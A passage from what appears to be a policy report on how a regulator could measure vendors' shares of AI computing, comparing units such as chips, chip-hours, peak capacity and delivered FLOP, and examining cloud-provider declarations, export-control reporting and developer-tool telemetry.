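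Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave, a large cloud company specialising in AI, took about three months to deploy new chips in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. A three-month delay matters in a year when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as the year before.

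Analysts don't agree on what to count as an AI chip either. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year. Much of the difference is probably because DIGITIMES counts only high-end cloud chips. A rule would need to set a minimum speed for the chips it includes, and a low minimum would favour whichever vendor sells the most small chips.

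### How Epoch AI and Rhodium Group build their measures

Nobody publishes a full list of chips, so Epoch estimates how many there are by dividing vendors' reported revenue by estimated prices. It then multiplies the number of each chip model by that model's speed relative to an H100, which gives a total in H100 equivalents. It assigns the chips to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch runs the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges and reports the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

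Converting dollars to chips takes some care, because large buyers pay less. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

Epoch takes *h* as about 50% and *d* as 5% to 10%, which gives the big cloud companies 3% to 6% more chips than you would estimate from their share of spending. Ownership is otherwise the easiest total to assemble. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so a regulator could cover most of it by writing to those five. Their answers would show who owned the chips, but not who used them or through what software.

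*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares whole economies: China and a bloc of the United States and its partners. It divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to applications. It converts market shares for individual products into scores from 0 to 4 and averages them. For cloud computing, it adds up data-centre capacity and capital spending company by company, and finds that American AI firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by ten to one in 2025, up from five to one in 2022 and 2023.

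The scores make magnets and cloud computing comparable, which no physical unit could do. But averaging can hide a serious gap, because a layer with one product at 4 and another at 0 scores the same as a layer with both at 2. None of the eight layers covers the software between the chip and the model, so a change in CUDA's position might not affect the scores at all. Epoch's method is the better starting point for a stack share, but a regulator would have to add hours of use and evidence about software, neither of which Epoch set out to measure.

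### One example in four units

Suppose two vendors supply all the AI chips in a country. Vendor A has 60,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second. Customers use them 70% of the time, at 40% utilisation. Vendor B has 140,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 400 trillion operations per second. Customers use them 60% of the time, at 25% utilisation. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

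| Unit | Vendor A | Vendor B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 60,000 | 140,000 | 30% |
| Chip-hours in a day | 60,000 × 24 × 0.7 = 1.008 million | 140,000 × 24 × 0.6 = 2.016 million | 33% |
| Peak capacity, operations per second | 60,000 × 10^15 = 6.0 × 10^19 | 140,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 5.6 × 10^19 | 52% |
| Delivered computation, operations per second on average | 6.0 × 10^19 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.68 × 10^19 | 5.6 × 10^19 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.84 × 10^19 | 67% |

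B has more than two thirds of the chips but does only a third of the computation. Most of this reversal comes from speed, since A's chips are 2.5 times as fast. A's chips also have 1.6 times the utilisation and 1.17 times the hours of use. Multiplying these three factors gives A 4.67 times as much computation per chip. B has 2.33 times as many chips, so A delivers twice as much computation in total.

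Without utilisation data, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and hours of use gives A a share of 56%. That is much closer to 67% than the share from a count of chips, but it still understates A's lead.

### What each unit rewards and hides

**Chips** are the simplest unit to count, but counting them gives vendors of slow, cheap chips a larger share than measuring computing power does. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, which gives Huawei 20% of their joint output. In H100-equivalents, the forecast is 0.88 million for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's share under 4%. In China, the choice of unit can change which company is ahead. Nvidia shipped more cards there than Huawei in 2025, but many of its recent Chinese sales had been of the slowed-down H20. Epoch found that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as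 the country's main source of computing power, measured by rated speed.

**Chip-hours** leave out machines that sit in a warehouse, and cloud companies already record these hours for billing. Epoch used chip-hours to check its estimate of CoreWeave's chips. It assumed that customers rented the chips for 80% of the available hours at $2 or $3 an hour, which implied revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. But an hour on an old A100 counts the same as an hour on the newest chip, and a chip that is rented but idle still adds to the total.

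TPP and the H100-equivalent measure **peak capacity**, which accounts for arithmetic speed but not memory. AI models spend much of their time moving data, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls operations "only half the story". The H20, for example, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving models because its memory is so fast. By ChinaTalk's figures, H20s make up 77% of the Nvidia chips China bought legally but only 51% of their H100-equivalents.

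Some analysts instead measure capacity in electric power, which overstates the computing share of less efficient chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on chip owners to put China's share of world AI computing at around 11% in gigawatts, about double its share in H100-equivalents. Rhodium corrects for this when it forecasts energy supply. Huawei's large Ascend 910C system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power, so Rhodium reduces the 280 gigawatts China could supply to data centres in 2030 to the equivalent of about 110.

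**Delivered FLOP**, the number of operations that chips actually perform, comes closest to the ordinary meaning of computing done. It rises when a vendor's software keeps its chips busy, which seems right for a measure of software's share. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their rated performance, partly because CANN is less mature than CUDA. However, the regulator has to estimate the count from bills or hardware measurements, and some of the operations are wasted. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, for instance, and counting only the operations the model needs would exclude these repeats. Delivered FLOP also gives little weight to a chip that mostly waits for memory while it serves users, however useful its answers are.

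**Number formats** affect any count of operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and vendors tend to advertise the speed for the shortest format. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and has no 4-bit mode. The two chips therefore look equal when compared at their top speeds, even though the H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits.

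TPP adjusts for number format by multiplying speed by bit length, which gives the same result in each format as long as halving the length doubles the speed. On Nvidia's B300, going from 8 bits to 4 triples the speed, from about 4,500 trillion operations per second to 13,500 trillion. TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4, and US rules use the higher figure. Epoch avoids the problem in its ownership data by using 8-bit speeds for all chips except those that only work at 16 bits or more.

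In the worked example, if A had quoted its speed at 8 bits and B at 16, and B's chips ran twice as fast at 8 bits, then A's share of peak capacity would be 35%, not 52%, with both vendors measured at 8 bits. If B's customers also ran their jobs at 8 bits and still reached 25% of the higher peak, the two vendors would deliver equal amounts of computation. Even in a correct count, a 4-bit operation has the same weight as a 16-bit one, so a regulator should record the number format alongside the count.

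**Spending** is easier to audit than operations, but it inflates the share of vendors that charge high prices. Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At those prices, a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed and about the same memory bandwidth. Chips that companies design for themselves have no market price. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, or a little over $6,000 each. TPUs cost less than Nvidia's chips partly because they are slower and partly because Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, which a spending share would count as computing.

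**Tokens**, which Krishnan suggested, measure what users receive. They leave out training and the recommender systems that take up much of the AI computing at companies such as Meta. A token share would also count tokens from all models equally, even though some take far more computation than others. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) it uses. Rhodium cites a report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the largest American models use 800 billion parameters at a time and Chinese ones tens of billions. A token from an 800-billion-parameter model would take 20 times as much computation as one from a 40-billion-parameter model.

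The number of **developers** using a platform indicates very little about how much computing runs on it, though it may help predict the platform's future, since developers' habits keep it going. A few hundred engineers at a large lab can use more computing than many thousands of students, and anyone who works with both CUDA and CANN is counted twice. Download counts have a similar weakness. Rhodium found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American ones for 31%, while Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI computing power.

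### Matching the unit to the question

| What the regulator wants to know | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the world's AI work runs on CUDA | All AI computing used in a year | Delivered FLOP |
| How large a model a country's firms could train | Chips they can use at home and abroad | Peak capacity at a fixed number format |
| Whether buyers are changing vendors | New sales in a year | Peak capacity sold |
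| Which vendor earns the most from AI | New sales or rentals in a year | Spending |
| Whose models people use | All requests to AI models | Tokens, separated by size of model |
| How hard it would be to leave CUDA | Organisations that use it | A survey of their code and staff |

Sacks's 80% target belongs in the top row if he meant computing actually performed. Where utilisation is unknown, chip-hours multiplied by peak speed are the best substitute, as long as the regulator labels the published figures that way. In the example, this substitute lowered A's share from 67% to 56%, which would move a vendor from above a 60% limit to below it.

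## Cloud-provider declarations and compute accounting

Delivered computation is the most natural unit for a share of AI work, but it is hard to observe from outside a data centre. Data-centre operators are better placed to observe it because they bill customers for chip time and monitor the chips for faults. A regulator could require all cloud providers to file declarations, which are regular reports on their chips and how they are used, and then add up the reported figures.

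Two papers explain how to measure the computing that a cloud provider's customers use, but not which software they run. Applying their methods to CUDA's share is an inference, though a small one under the runtime definition, because almost every job on an Nvidia chip uses Nvidia's driver.

### What cloud providers already record

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, introduced the term *compute accounting* for estimating how much computation a customer used. They wanted cloud providers to help governments oversee the companies that train the most powerful AI models, much as banks keep records on their customers and help to stop illicit payments. To find out what was feasible, they interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CoreWeave. They sort the records into five levels. (A node is a single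 computer in a data centre, often with several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.)

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by altering the workload, which probably slows it down |
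| Node | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

This pattern is convenient for measuring a stack share because the most important facts, the kind of chip and the number of hours, are in billing records that customers can hardly alter. The provider could still misreport these facts.

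Heim and colleagues wanted to oversee only the largest training runs and deployments, so their scheme leaves out the vast majority of workloads. A stack share has to count those workloads too, which is a reason to ask each provider for totals instead of a file on every customer.

Accelerator hours also include some graphics and scientific computing. To exclude these, a provider would need workload classification, which infers the type of task from technical traces and is sometimes wrong. It would be simpler to count all work on accelerators and label the total as accelerator use.

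### Two ways to estimate use

Compute accounting starts from what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, which is the speed of the chips a customer has rented multiplied by the time it has them. The customer might use this budget for one large training run, several small ones or a service that answers users' questions. In each case, the budget is the most computing that any single task could use, and the provider can calculate it without knowing what the task is.

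A provider can make a *theoretical* estimate using only the bill and the chip's specifications. It adds up the peak speed of the accelerators assigned to a customer, then multiplies by the rental time and an assumed average utilisation. Providers already record rental time because they rent out machines on demand by the second or hour and reserve them for days or months.

The amount of compute a provider declares depends heavily on which peak chip speed it uses. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia lists about 990 trillion at 16 bits for the main version of the H100, and at that speed the same run would need only about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues may have allowed for a slower version or a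 margin of error. If one provider used the lower speed and another the higher, a regulator couldn't sensibly add their declarations together.

An *empirical* estimate uses measurements from the hardware. Performance counters on the chip record things like the number of instructions executed. A provider can also measure the traffic between a chip and its memory, the traffic between nodes, and power draw. It can measure power without access to the customer's machine, but power doesn't rise in proportion to work done, so someone has to calibrate the readings for each model of chip.

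Reading a chip's counters may require a tool from its vendor, and vendors' tools don't always measure what you would expect from their labels. The "GPU utilisation" that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool prints is the percentage of time during which the chip was running anything. A chip can show 95% on that measure while performing 40% of the operations it could. A provider that declared 95% instead of 40% would report more than twice the computation its customers used. Nvidia also offers finer counters, including one for how often the chip's matrix units are active.

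### From logs to a half-yearly report

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn compute accounting into a four-step audit procedure that they think the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could put in place in about a year. They designed it for a possible rule that would let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limited how much computation they supplied to customers outside the United States.

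First, the provider collects its billing or usage records and the logs that show which machines it assigned to which customers, and links them to each customer's identifier. It adds measurements of utilisation or power draw where it has them.

Next, it calculates each customer's computation:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Suppose a customer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 30 days. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

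10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 1% of the 10^26 operations in Heim and colleagues' example.

*Utilisation* and *active seconds* have to cover the same period. If the customer's chips sat idle for a fifth of the month and ran at 40% utilisation the rest of the time, the active seconds fall by a fifth and the total is 8.3 × 10^23. But if the provider measured utilisation over the whole month, the average is already down to 32%, and multiplying it by the shorter active time would subtract the idle time twice.

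A provider that can't measure utilisation may estimate it from power draw or assume a default. A default is a reasonable stopgap for a limit on one customer. But if every vendor's chips are given the same default, it cancels out of a stack's share because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The share then depends only on chip-hours multiplied by peak speed, which understated vendor A's lead in the earlier example. To calculate the share more accurately, a regulator needs separate utilisation figures for CUDA, CANN and the other stacks, preferably measured on a sample of real jobs.

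In the third step, the provider adds up the chip-hours used by each customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed. In the worked case, the bill should show 720,000 chip-hours. If the job logs account for only 500,000, either the chips were idle for the other 220,000 or the logs are incomplete.

Finally, the provider reports each customer's total FLOP to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year, with supporting billing and utilisation records. Avellar and Grunewald favour outside auditors because BIS has little staff time to spare. Neither the system for accrediting auditors nor the proposed online platform for submitting documents exists yet.

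They rate this kind of audit as relatively invasive and moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated company could evade it. Both ratings are their own judgements and do not come from a trial. To limit the burden, they suggest applying it only to customers above some number of chip-hours per quarter, in places where the risk of prohibited use is high.

The November 2026 rule has since limited rented capacity, but an operator can comply with it without ever calculating FLOP.

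### From customers to software

To get from customers' computation to a stack share, the regulator would group the same figures by software:

Vendor's stack share = FLOP on accelerators running the vendor's runtime ÷ FLOP on all accelerators

The provider therefore has to know which runtime each chip was using. Several of its ordinary records can indicate this, some more reliably than others. The table is inferred from how cloud services work, since neither paper covers this.

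| Record | What it reveals about the stack | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model on the bill | The chip's vendor, and so almost always the runtime's vendor | Yes |
| Driver name and version | Whether the vendor's own driver was loaded | Yes, if the provider manages the machine; often not if the customer does |
| Machine image | Which driver and framework were on the machine when it started | Yes, for images the provider supplies |
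| Power draw and chip counters | Whether the chip was working, and roughly how hard | Power usually, counters sometimes |
| Libraries, kernels and source code | Custom CUDA code, or a translation layer | Only with access to the customer's software |

In almost every case, the chip model is enough to determine whether computing runs on the vendor's software. The driver record can confirm this, but whether a provider has one depends on the service it sells. In a managed service, the provider installs and updates the driver. When a customer rents a whole machine and is its only administrator, the provider may know only which chips it contains.

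A machine image is the saved copy of a disk from which a rented machine starts. Cloud companies offer images with Nvidia's driver and PyTorch already installed, and they know how many customers choose each one. But customers can replace the installed software or bring their own images, so the image is only a clue to what software ran.

To determine reliably which framework a job used or whether it contained custom kernels, a provider would have to inspect the customer's software. Heim and colleagues consider such access unacceptable, but they hope that confidential computing, which lets a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, will eventually make it unnecessary.

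Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers collect statements from customers about what they are running, and follow up when a statement conflicts with the technical data. A provider could add a question about software. The answers would be most useful for machines whose driver the provider can't see.

### A minimal declaration form

A provider could file one row for each model of chip in each country, every six months. The right-hand column gives an invented example that covers 1,000 chips like those in the worked case for the 181 days from January to June, or 4.344 million chip-hours.

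| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner of the chips, and country | Provider P, Norway |
| Chip model | Nvidia H100 |
| Peak speed, with number format | 10^15 FLOP per second, 16-bit |
| Chips at the start and end of the period, with dates of changes | 1,000 and 1,000, no changes |
| Chip-hours rented to final customers | 2.6 million |
| Chip-hours rented to other cloud companies, with their names | 0.5 million, Provider Q |
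| Chip-hours for the owner's own work | 0.9 million |
| Chip-hours neither rented nor used | 0.344 million |
| Average utilisation over the rented and own-use hours, and how the provider obtained it | 40%, from counters |
| Runtime, in chip-hours | Nvidia 3.9 million, unknown 0.1 million |

The regulator can then calculate that the chips, which were in use for 4 million hours (1.44 × 10^10 seconds), delivered about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's runtime accounts for between 97.5% and 100% of that, depending on what ran in the unknown hours. Publishing this range is more honest than assigning the unknown hours to Nvidia without saying so, even if most of them belong there.

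Averaging utilisation over all rented and own-use hours avoids the double subtraction described earlier. The provider doesn't have to work out which seconds were active.

The form requires no customer names, except those of other cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald ask for more because a limit on what each customer may use requires a total for each customer, which is not needed to calculate a stack share. If the regulator wants the share for a particular country's companies, including their use of chips abroad, the form needs one more field, where the provider breaks down its hours by the country in which the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters.

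The November rule already pushes many data centres to gather this information and keep it current. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after its chips arrive, so checking only at purchase is not enough.

### Counting each chip once

The simplest way to avoid double counting when cloud companies rent from one another is to have only the owner of a chip report its hours. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach in its guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule, which had the owner of the computing hardware apply for authorisation because a single data centre can involve many companies. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that one company may own the building and another the chips, while others may handle security or have access to the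 computing power.

The owner of the chips reports their hours but may not know how they were used. Suppose Provider P leases 100 chips to Provider Q, which rents them to its own customers. P knows the chip model and the length of the lease, while Q knows the driver and the utilisation. Q could report the driver and utilisation under P's name without adding the hours to its own total. Because each provider's filing names the other, the regulator can also check that their figures match.

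Resellers outside the regulator's country are harder to regulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have required the providers' foreign resellers to do the same. A stack declaration could also cover these resellers if their contracts with providers required them to report their utilisation figures.

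Chips also change owners. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale since the November rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. If a buyer and a seller each declared every chip they had held during the half-year, any B300s sold between them would be counted twice. The form prevents this by recording the dates of changes.

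A provider's own use is easy to leave out because it isn't billed, but Google's TPUs alone make it too large to ignore. Heim and colleagues count companies such as Meta, which mainly supply computing to themselves, as compute providers, and warn that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by labelling its usage as internal. The data should exist, because large operators schedule and monitor internal jobs too. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research based on such records.

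A hypothetical country shows how much these mistakes can matter. Its Nvidia chips deliver 110 units of computation a year. Company A's own Nvidia chips deliver 80 of these, 60 for customers and 20 for its own work. The other 30 come from chips that Company B leases to Company A, which rents them out. Other vendors' chips deliver 90 units, including 40 from chips that Company A designed and uses for its own work.

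| Method | Nvidia | All chips | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit counted once | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| Leased chips counted twice | 140 | 230 | 61% |
| Companies' own use left out | 90 | 140 | 64% |
| Both mistakes | 120 | 170 | 71% |

Both mistakes raise Nvidia's share in this example because the leased chips are Nvidia's and most of the work left out runs on chips A designed. With a different mix of chips, they could lower it. Real markets probably resemble the example, since smaller cloud companies mostly rent out Nvidia chips and the big users of in-house chips are the companies that designed them.

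A limit on each customer's computing has a serious weakness, because a company could stay below it at each of three clouds and still exceed it in total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, so that a developer can't hide a large training run by splitting it among several clouds.

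This problem hardly affects a stack share. If a customer uses 300 chips at each of three clouds, the three declarations add up to 900 chips, and nobody has to know that one company used them all. The problem returns if the regulator exempts small customers, because a company that split its work finely enough would drop out of the total, along with the many customers who really are small. Small customers may well use a different mix of chips from the largest labs, so providers should report small customers' combined use rather than leave it out.

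### What companies already have to report

BIS came fairly close to such a form with its Data Center Validated End User programme, which lets approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The October 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) requires operators to report every January and July. Each report should include, as appropriate, an inventory of the chips received, the dates they arrived, a description of how the operator is using its computing power, and a list of current customers with a description of their use. BIS can also inspect the records on site.

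Adding a question about drivers to those reports would be a small change, but totaling the existing answers would be harder because the rule calls for descriptions without prescribing a unit. One operator could describe its computing as "model training and inference" and another could send a table of chip-hours.

The reports also come from a small group of operators. BIS expected the rule to generate ten applications, and data centres in China and other countries under a US arms embargo are ineligible. Most operators face lighter duties. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules for exporters don't require inventory logs, and that BIS's licence and shipping records show how many chips have gone to a place over time but not how many are there now.

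President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed a broader reporting duty on companies, but only for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit speed. Heim and colleagues observed that this threshold was too high to cover every cluster able to train a leading model. It would have missed far more of the machines that serve users. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

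The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have barred each company it covered from placing more than 25% of its computing power outside a favoured group of countries, or more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Companies headquartered in the United States would also have had to keep at least half of their computing power at home. To comply, each company would have had to calculate shares of its own computing power.

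To show that it met these limits, a company would have needed a worldwide inventory of its chips, converted to TPP and sorted by country. This calculation resembles that of a stack share, but it groups chips by location instead of software. It is also much easier, because a company can locate its own chips far more easily than a regulator can determine what software everyone's chips are running. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how well companies would have managed even this easier calculation.

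BIS had to consider double counting. It explained in its guidance that when a company obtained its own allocation of computing power in a country, the company's chips would stop counting against that country's allocation.

Nvidia's reported 51% quota for non-Chinese customers is an imperfect private precedent. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia's sales staff communicated the quota orally and only for new contracts (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

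Accounts differ on what the 51% measures. Stan's first article refers to services, while *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a revenue threshold. Stan's later article says Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms.

These versions can give opposite results. Suppose a provider rents 55 of every 100 chips to Chinese companies at $3 an hour and the other 45 to everyone else at $4. Chinese customers account for 55% of the chips but only 48% of the revenue, so the provider breaks the quota on one reading and meets it on another. With only a verbal instruction, the provider can't find out which reading applies.

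According to the later article, which cites a CNBC report, some sellers of Nvidia chips have since gone further and refuse to supply any provider that will rent any of the chips' capacity to Chinese companies. A ban is much easier to check than a quota, because a single Chinese customer is enough to show a violation and nobody has to calculate a percentage. The sellers' reasons aren't public, but a regulator choosing between a share-based rule and a simpler one would face the same difference in effort.

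Competition authorities have the clearest power to demand data on market shares. Heim and colleagues mention that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission have opened inquiries into the large cloud companies. The CMA can use the Enterprise Act 2002 to compel companies to hand over information for a market investigation. It finished its cloud investigation in July 2025 and found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure.

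That is an official market share, based on data that companies were required to provide. It measures spending on all cloud services, and AI chips are only part of that. An authority could use the same kind of power to collect data on chip-hours and driver versions, but it would need a reason within its remit, such as a suspicion that a vendor was using its software to shut out rival chips.

A regulator's estimate also depends on the source of its power. BIS can attach reporting conditions to American chips wherever they go, but it has no such power over a data centre that contains only Chinese chips. Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres about a year ago, so those sites will increasingly fall outside any declaration that BIS could demand. In the invented country above, if the declarations covered all the computation on Nvidia chips but only half the computation on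 other chips, Nvidia's share would appear to be 71% instead of 55%.

The European Union's reporting rules for data centres avoid this bias within the EU because they depend on a site's size. Heim and colleagues report that operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment had to file figures on energy use, installed power and data traffic by May 2024, whichever company made their chips. A stack declaration built on that model would treat Nvidia and Huawei alike, but it would still need China's cooperation to cover computing there. Without that cooperation, a regulator would have to rely on outside estimates of Chinese chip production and use.

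## Usage data from developer tools

Where a regulator can't demand declarations, it might still learn something from the tools programmers use. Programmers in many countries install the same open-source packages, some of which send their makers a short report each time they run. These reports are *telemetry*, usage data that software or hardware sends to its maker or operator. Download counts, token counts, surveys and research papers offer similar clues.

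Most of these sources record events, such as a download or a program starting, so a regulator would have to estimate how much computing each one represents.

| Source | Event it records | Who holds the data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package downloads | One file downloaded | The package index | Whether anyone ran it, on which chip and for how long |
| Container pulls | One software image copied | The image registry | The same, though the image's name may give the chip |
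| Serving software | A program starting, then regular reports while it runs | The software's developers | How busy the chips were |
| Training software | A program starting | The software's developers | How long it ran, and on exactly how many chips |
| Fleet-management software | Continuous readings from each chip | The chip's vendor | Every other vendor's chips |
| Model routers | One request and its tokens | The router company | The chip, and the computation per token |
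| Developer surveys | One person's answer | The survey's organiser | How much computing that person uses |
| Research papers | One mention of a chip | Whoever compiles the index | The number of chips and hours |

### Package downloads and container pulls

Most Python programmers get their software from the Python Package Index, or PyPI, whose download log is public. The log has one row for each file downloaded, with the time, the package, its version and the program that fetched it. Anyone with a Google account can search it, so a regulator could compare downloads of Nvidia's and Huawei's packages in an afternoon.

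PyPI doesn't display download counts on its own pages, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Programmers' computers save and reuse copies of packages, which lowers the counts, while scripts that repeatedly download the same package raise them.

Automated downloads can far outnumber those made by people. In the 2025 talk *PyPI in the face*, Estève examined scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package with about 100 million downloads a month but only 1.2 million monthly website visitors. More than half the downloads came from machines running Amazon Linux, the operating system Amazon offers its cloud customers, and the most downloaded release in 2025 dated from December 2021. Estève's best guess is that automated cloud jobs rebuild their software from scratch each time, downloading everything again.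 These downloads are hard to filter out because only 10% to 15% of all downloads carried the label that marks automated testing systems.

Estève found that scikit-learn had 102 million downloads in May 2025, while joblib, a package it needs, had 87 million. Joblib should have at least as many downloads as scikit-learn, and there is no good explanation for why it doesn't. Estève thinks download counts can give a very rough idea of a trend, but considers it misleading to use them to compare two packages. Calculating a stack share from downloads would require that kind of comparison.

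The serving program vLLM is an example of how loosely installations relate to the number of GPUs in use. vLLM (2026) counted more than 5.6 million installations a month through Python's package installer. *Project Update*, a slide presentation by Smith, one of vLLM's main developers, puts the number of GPUs running it around the clock at more than 500,000. That makes about 11 installations per GPU every month, or around 90 per machine if each machine has eight GPUs, so most of the installations can't be new servers.

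vLLM also has more than 2.5 million *container pulls* a month. A container image bundles a program with the other software it needs, and a pull copies that image to a machine. Pulls can say more about hardware than package downloads do. vLLM Ascend's *Installation Guide*, for the plug-in that lets vLLM run on Huawei's chips, lists separate images for different Ascend families, with endings such as "a3" and "a5" in their names. The registry that stores the images therefore knows which family each pull was for, though not whether anyone then ran the program for a minute or a year.

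In China, much of this activity goes through mirrors, where another organisation hosts a copy of a package index or registry. According to PyPI Stats, a website that summarises the download log, mirrors don't report their users' downloads to PyPI. If a mirror fetches a package once and passes it on to 10,000 users, PyPI records one download.

A regulator counting PyPI downloads of torch_npu, Huawei's PyTorch adapter, could miss many of the people it most wanted to find, because users can also download it elsewhere. The installation command in the guide for vLLM's Ascend plug-in adds a package index on Huawei's cloud, and the guide suggests two Chinese mirrors, one of them at Nanjing University, to anyone who finds the main registry slow. According to vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2025), the December 2025 version needed a torch_npu release that was on Huawei's mirror, and users had to install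 it themselves.

Mirrors can also inflate the download count of a package that few people use, because they copy it regardless of demand. Estève gives the example of skore, a new package with about 2,200 downloads in March 2025. The two standard installers, pip and uv, accounted for only 29% of those downloads, and a program for building mirrors accounted for 35%.

### Reports from serving and training software

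Reports from running software come much closer to measuring computing. vLLM sends them by default. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* includes the cloud provider, the processor, the number and type of accelerators, the kind of model and the vLLM version, but no user's name. Users can turn the reports off with a one-line setting or by creating a file.

vLLM sends a usage report when it starts and a shorter one every ten minutes after that. The reports share a random identifier, so the developers can link them and calculate chip-hours. A server with eight chips that runs for a day sends about 144 short reports, each representing 80 chip-minutes, which adds up to 192 chip-hours. A restarted server gets a new identifier, so the data are better for counting hours than for counting customers.

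Multiplying the number of chips by the hours can overstate usage. The machine in the published example has two Nvidia L4 chips, but another field indicates that vLLM wasn't splitting the model across chips, so it was probably using only one. The calculation would then give double the true figure. The reports also continue while a server waits for its next request, and the example doesn't show how busy the chips were.

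The vLLM project's review of 2024 includes a chart of GPU hours by hardware vendor, which may be the closest public data to a measure of stack share. The text around the chart gives no percentages. The project reports that total GPU hours grew about tenfold in six months, while monthly downloads grew 4.5 times over the year, so download figures would have badly understated the growth in use.

Such a chart would be least reliable for Huawei. vLLM's reporting code identifies chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, but not Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 a user asked the developers of the vLLM Ascend plug-in to add usage reports (*support V1 report_usage_stats in vllm-ascend*, 2025), and the request was still open a year later. Thousands of Ascend chips could be serving models through vLLM without adding any identifiable hours to Huawei's total. The software also drops a report if it can't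 reach vLLM's server, as would happen in a data centre that blocks outgoing connections.

Nvidia collects similar reports from its serving software, TensorRT-LLM. The reports include the type of GPU and the kind of model. The software stops sending them when it detects an automated test, which avoids one of the problems with download counts. But TensorRT-LLM runs only on Nvidia's chips, so the reports can't be used to measure how much computing runs on other vendors' chips.

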